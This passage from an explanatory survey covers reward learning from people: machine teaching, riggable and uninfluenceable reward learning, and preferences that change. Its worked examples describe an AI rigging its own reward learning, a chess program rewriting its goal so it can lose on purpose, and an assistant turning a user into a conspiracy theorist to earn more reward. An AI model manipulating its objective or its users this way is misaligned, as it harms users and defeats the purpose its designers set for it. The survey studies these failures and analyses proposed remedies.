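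Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that a teacher like this can bring the learner's policy within $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's in total reward, using a number of demonstrations that grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Each halving of the error therefore takes roughly the same number of extra demonstrations. The proof requires that the teacher know suitable target weights and always have a demonstration that moves the learner almost straight towards them, and that the learner's reward model can represent the teacher's reward function.

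Real users don't know how an assistant updates its weights, so a second teacher in the paper tests the learner every five demonstrations and then demonstrates whatever it currently does worst. In a driving simulator, both teachers taught much faster than one who chose demonstrations at random. The learner could already avoid cars and stones, so the second teacher concentrated on new skills, such as keeping away from pedestrians and staying off the grass.

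The teaching method failed when the learner couldn't represent the teacher's reward. This teacher liked driving in the lane reserved for shared cars, but not when police were present, and no weighted sum of the learner's features could express that combination. The teacher kept demonstrating the same kind of road while the learner made no progress, and the learner did worse overall than with random demonstrations. Kamalaruban and colleagues also point out that a malicious teacher could just as easily mislead a learner that follows a good teacher so quickly.

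Users benefit from concealing their preferences when the observer will use what it learns against them. *Incentive Decision Processes* (Reddi and Brunskill, 2012) gives the example of a landlord who pays a tenant's heating bill and offers the tenant money each month to accept a lower temperature. The landlord doesn't know the smallest payment $t$ that the tenant would accept. If the tenant accepts an offer of $\delta$, then $t \leq \delta$, and if the tenant refuses, $t > \delta$. With one alternative temperature and $K$ possible payments, the landlord's belief is always the original one cut down to a range, so there are at most $K(K+1)/2$ beliefs to plan for, which makes the POMDP easy to solve. The landlord only needs to keep the total cost low, not to find $t$ exactly.

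These inferences hold for a tenant who considers only the current month. Suppose the colder flat bothers a tenant by \$8 a month and the landlord offers \$10 a month, rising to \$20 after a refusal. A tenant who accepts at once gains \$2 a month, or \$24 over a year. One who refuses the first offer and then accepts \$20 for eleven months gains \$132. The landlord would wrongly conclude from the refusal that the cold bothers this tenant by more than \$10 a month.

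Reddi and Brunskill prove that short-sighted users respond truthfully, and discuss strategic users only briefly. They defend the assumption that users are short-sighted for people who don't know their own preferences well, such as someone deciding how much to exercise, and for those who can't state them at all, such as a baby. The assumption is harder to defend for a tenant who knows that the landlord will adjust the next offer.

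### Learning that the assistant can steer

The observer's mistakes so far have been accidental, but an assistant can have an incentive to make them if it judges its success by the rewards it ends up inferring. After one morning, the earlier observer that always assumes $k = 1$ will on average assign $L = 5$ a probability of 0.62 if the assistant leaves the umbrella by the door, and 0.29 if the assistant puts it in the attic, where $k$ is 3. The attic looks better to the assistant because a user with $L = 2$ loses less by getting wet and is easier to satisfy.

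Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call such a learning process riggable. Let $h$ be a complete history and $\bar R(h)$ the average reward function that the process would infer from it. The process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar R(h)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ that the assistant could follow, starting from any point in the history. An observer that uses Bayes' rule with the correct $k$ passes this test in the umbrella example. Wherever the umbrella is, the average probability of $L = 5$ after a morning is still 0.50.

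Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who decides between two careers by asking a parent. Being a banker scores 10 by the standards of someone who wants to be a banker, and being a doctor scores 1 by the standards of someone who wants to be a doctor. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose what to want by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 from the score, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, for a total of 9 instead of 1, although this is the worse choice by both standards. They prove that every riggable process would lead to this kind of certain loss after some relabelling of its reward functions, and that no unriggable process does.

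An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program's goal is supposed to be a win for its own side. Before the toss, the program can reverse this rule so that its goal will be a win for the other side. The chance that its goal will be a win for white is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program gains by reversing the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

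Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix the right reward function and the assistant only discovers them. Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. For example, the assistant could maximize the reward that someone would have written down in an hour if nobody had switched it on, rather than the reward they actually write down. The assistant can still tamper with the written note, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the person would otherwise have written.

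They tested this in a small grid containing both parents, some money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each step costs 0.1. The counterfactual agent counts as correct whatever the mother would say, and the table scores both agents by that standard:

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
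| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The third row partly reflects the choice of standard, since the ordinary agent would score higher if the father's answer counted as correct. The first two rows show the pathologies more clearly because the agent knows in advance what both parents would say.

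The remedy is hard to implement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to specify it rigorously beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". In the umbrella example, the assistant would have to work out what the user would have done if the umbrella had stayed in its old place. That requires an accurate model of the user, which is what the assistant was trying to learn.

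### When the preferences themselves change

An uninfluenceable process assumes there is a fixed fact about what the user wants. Suppose a user has $L = 2$ for 100 mornings and $L = 5$ for the next 100. With $\beta = 2$ and a 30% chance of rain, they carry the umbrella on about 52% of the 200 mornings. An observer that assumes a single $L$ would estimate it at about 3.5, a value the user never had.

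*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) adds changing preferences to the MDP. The user has a state of mind $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and judges each event by the reward function $R_\theta$. The transition probabilities become $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$, so the assistant's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the world. The same event can then have different values, depending on which version of the user judges it.

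In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially gives this a reward of −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives further ones +100. If the assistant maximizes the sum of Bob's rewards, each scored by his preferences at that step, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, its best policy over three or more steps is to convert him, because the reward is −100 once and +100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have a similar objective.

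Judging everything by the user's initial preferences avoids this outcome but causes other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his preferences, it will keep him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he loses 10 per step by his new standards.

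Making the assistant plan less far ahead is not a reliable remedy either. A short-sighted assistant won't attempt kinds of influence that take many steps or bring rewards only slowly. But clickbait is rewarded immediately and reduces the user's trust later, so only an assistant that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
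|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Rewards turning users into people who are easier to please |
| The user at the end | Ignores any objections the user had before changing |
| The user at the start | Can lock in preferences the user would have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that, and can still encourage influence |
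| The user at each moment, with no change allowed in how preferences develop | May permit little more than doing nothing |
| The user at each moment, looking one step ahead | Makes the assistant less capable, and clickbait still pays |
| One version of the user that the designers choose | The designers have to know which version is right |
| Every version the user could become | May permit only doing nothing |

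The last objective is their own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every possible version of the user expects it to be at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Among the policies that pass this test, the assistant should choose one that can't be improved for one version of the user without making it worse for another. Suppose the umbrella user could come to have $L = 2$ or $L = 5$, and inaction means leaving the umbrella at home. Packing it is better for both versions only when the chance of rain is above 50%. Under this rule, a user with $L = 5$ would get wet on many mornings when they would have wanted the umbrella. In Bob's case, the two versions disagree completely, so only inaction passes the test.

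The test also needs a clear definition of inaction and a list of every version of themselves the user might become. A single strange but reachable version could veto nearly anything. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective will solve the problem, but they are cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences are changing.

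Some influence is welcome, as when a tutor gets a student interested in a subject. Carroll and colleagues show that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematics as Bob's, so we can't tell good influence from bad using the model alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related objection that an assistant judged by whether it satisfies the preferences people express could pass by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population whose norms change while its members use assistants.

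*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an assistant should follow a preference change that comes from careful thought, but might ignore one that comes from considering only part of the information. The assistant often can't tell from behaviour why a preference changed. If the umbrella user's $L$ rises from 2 to 5, they may have caught a bad cold in the rain, or they may have lost the habit of getting wet because an assistant packed the umbrella every day. In either case, they would carry the umbrella equally often afterwards.
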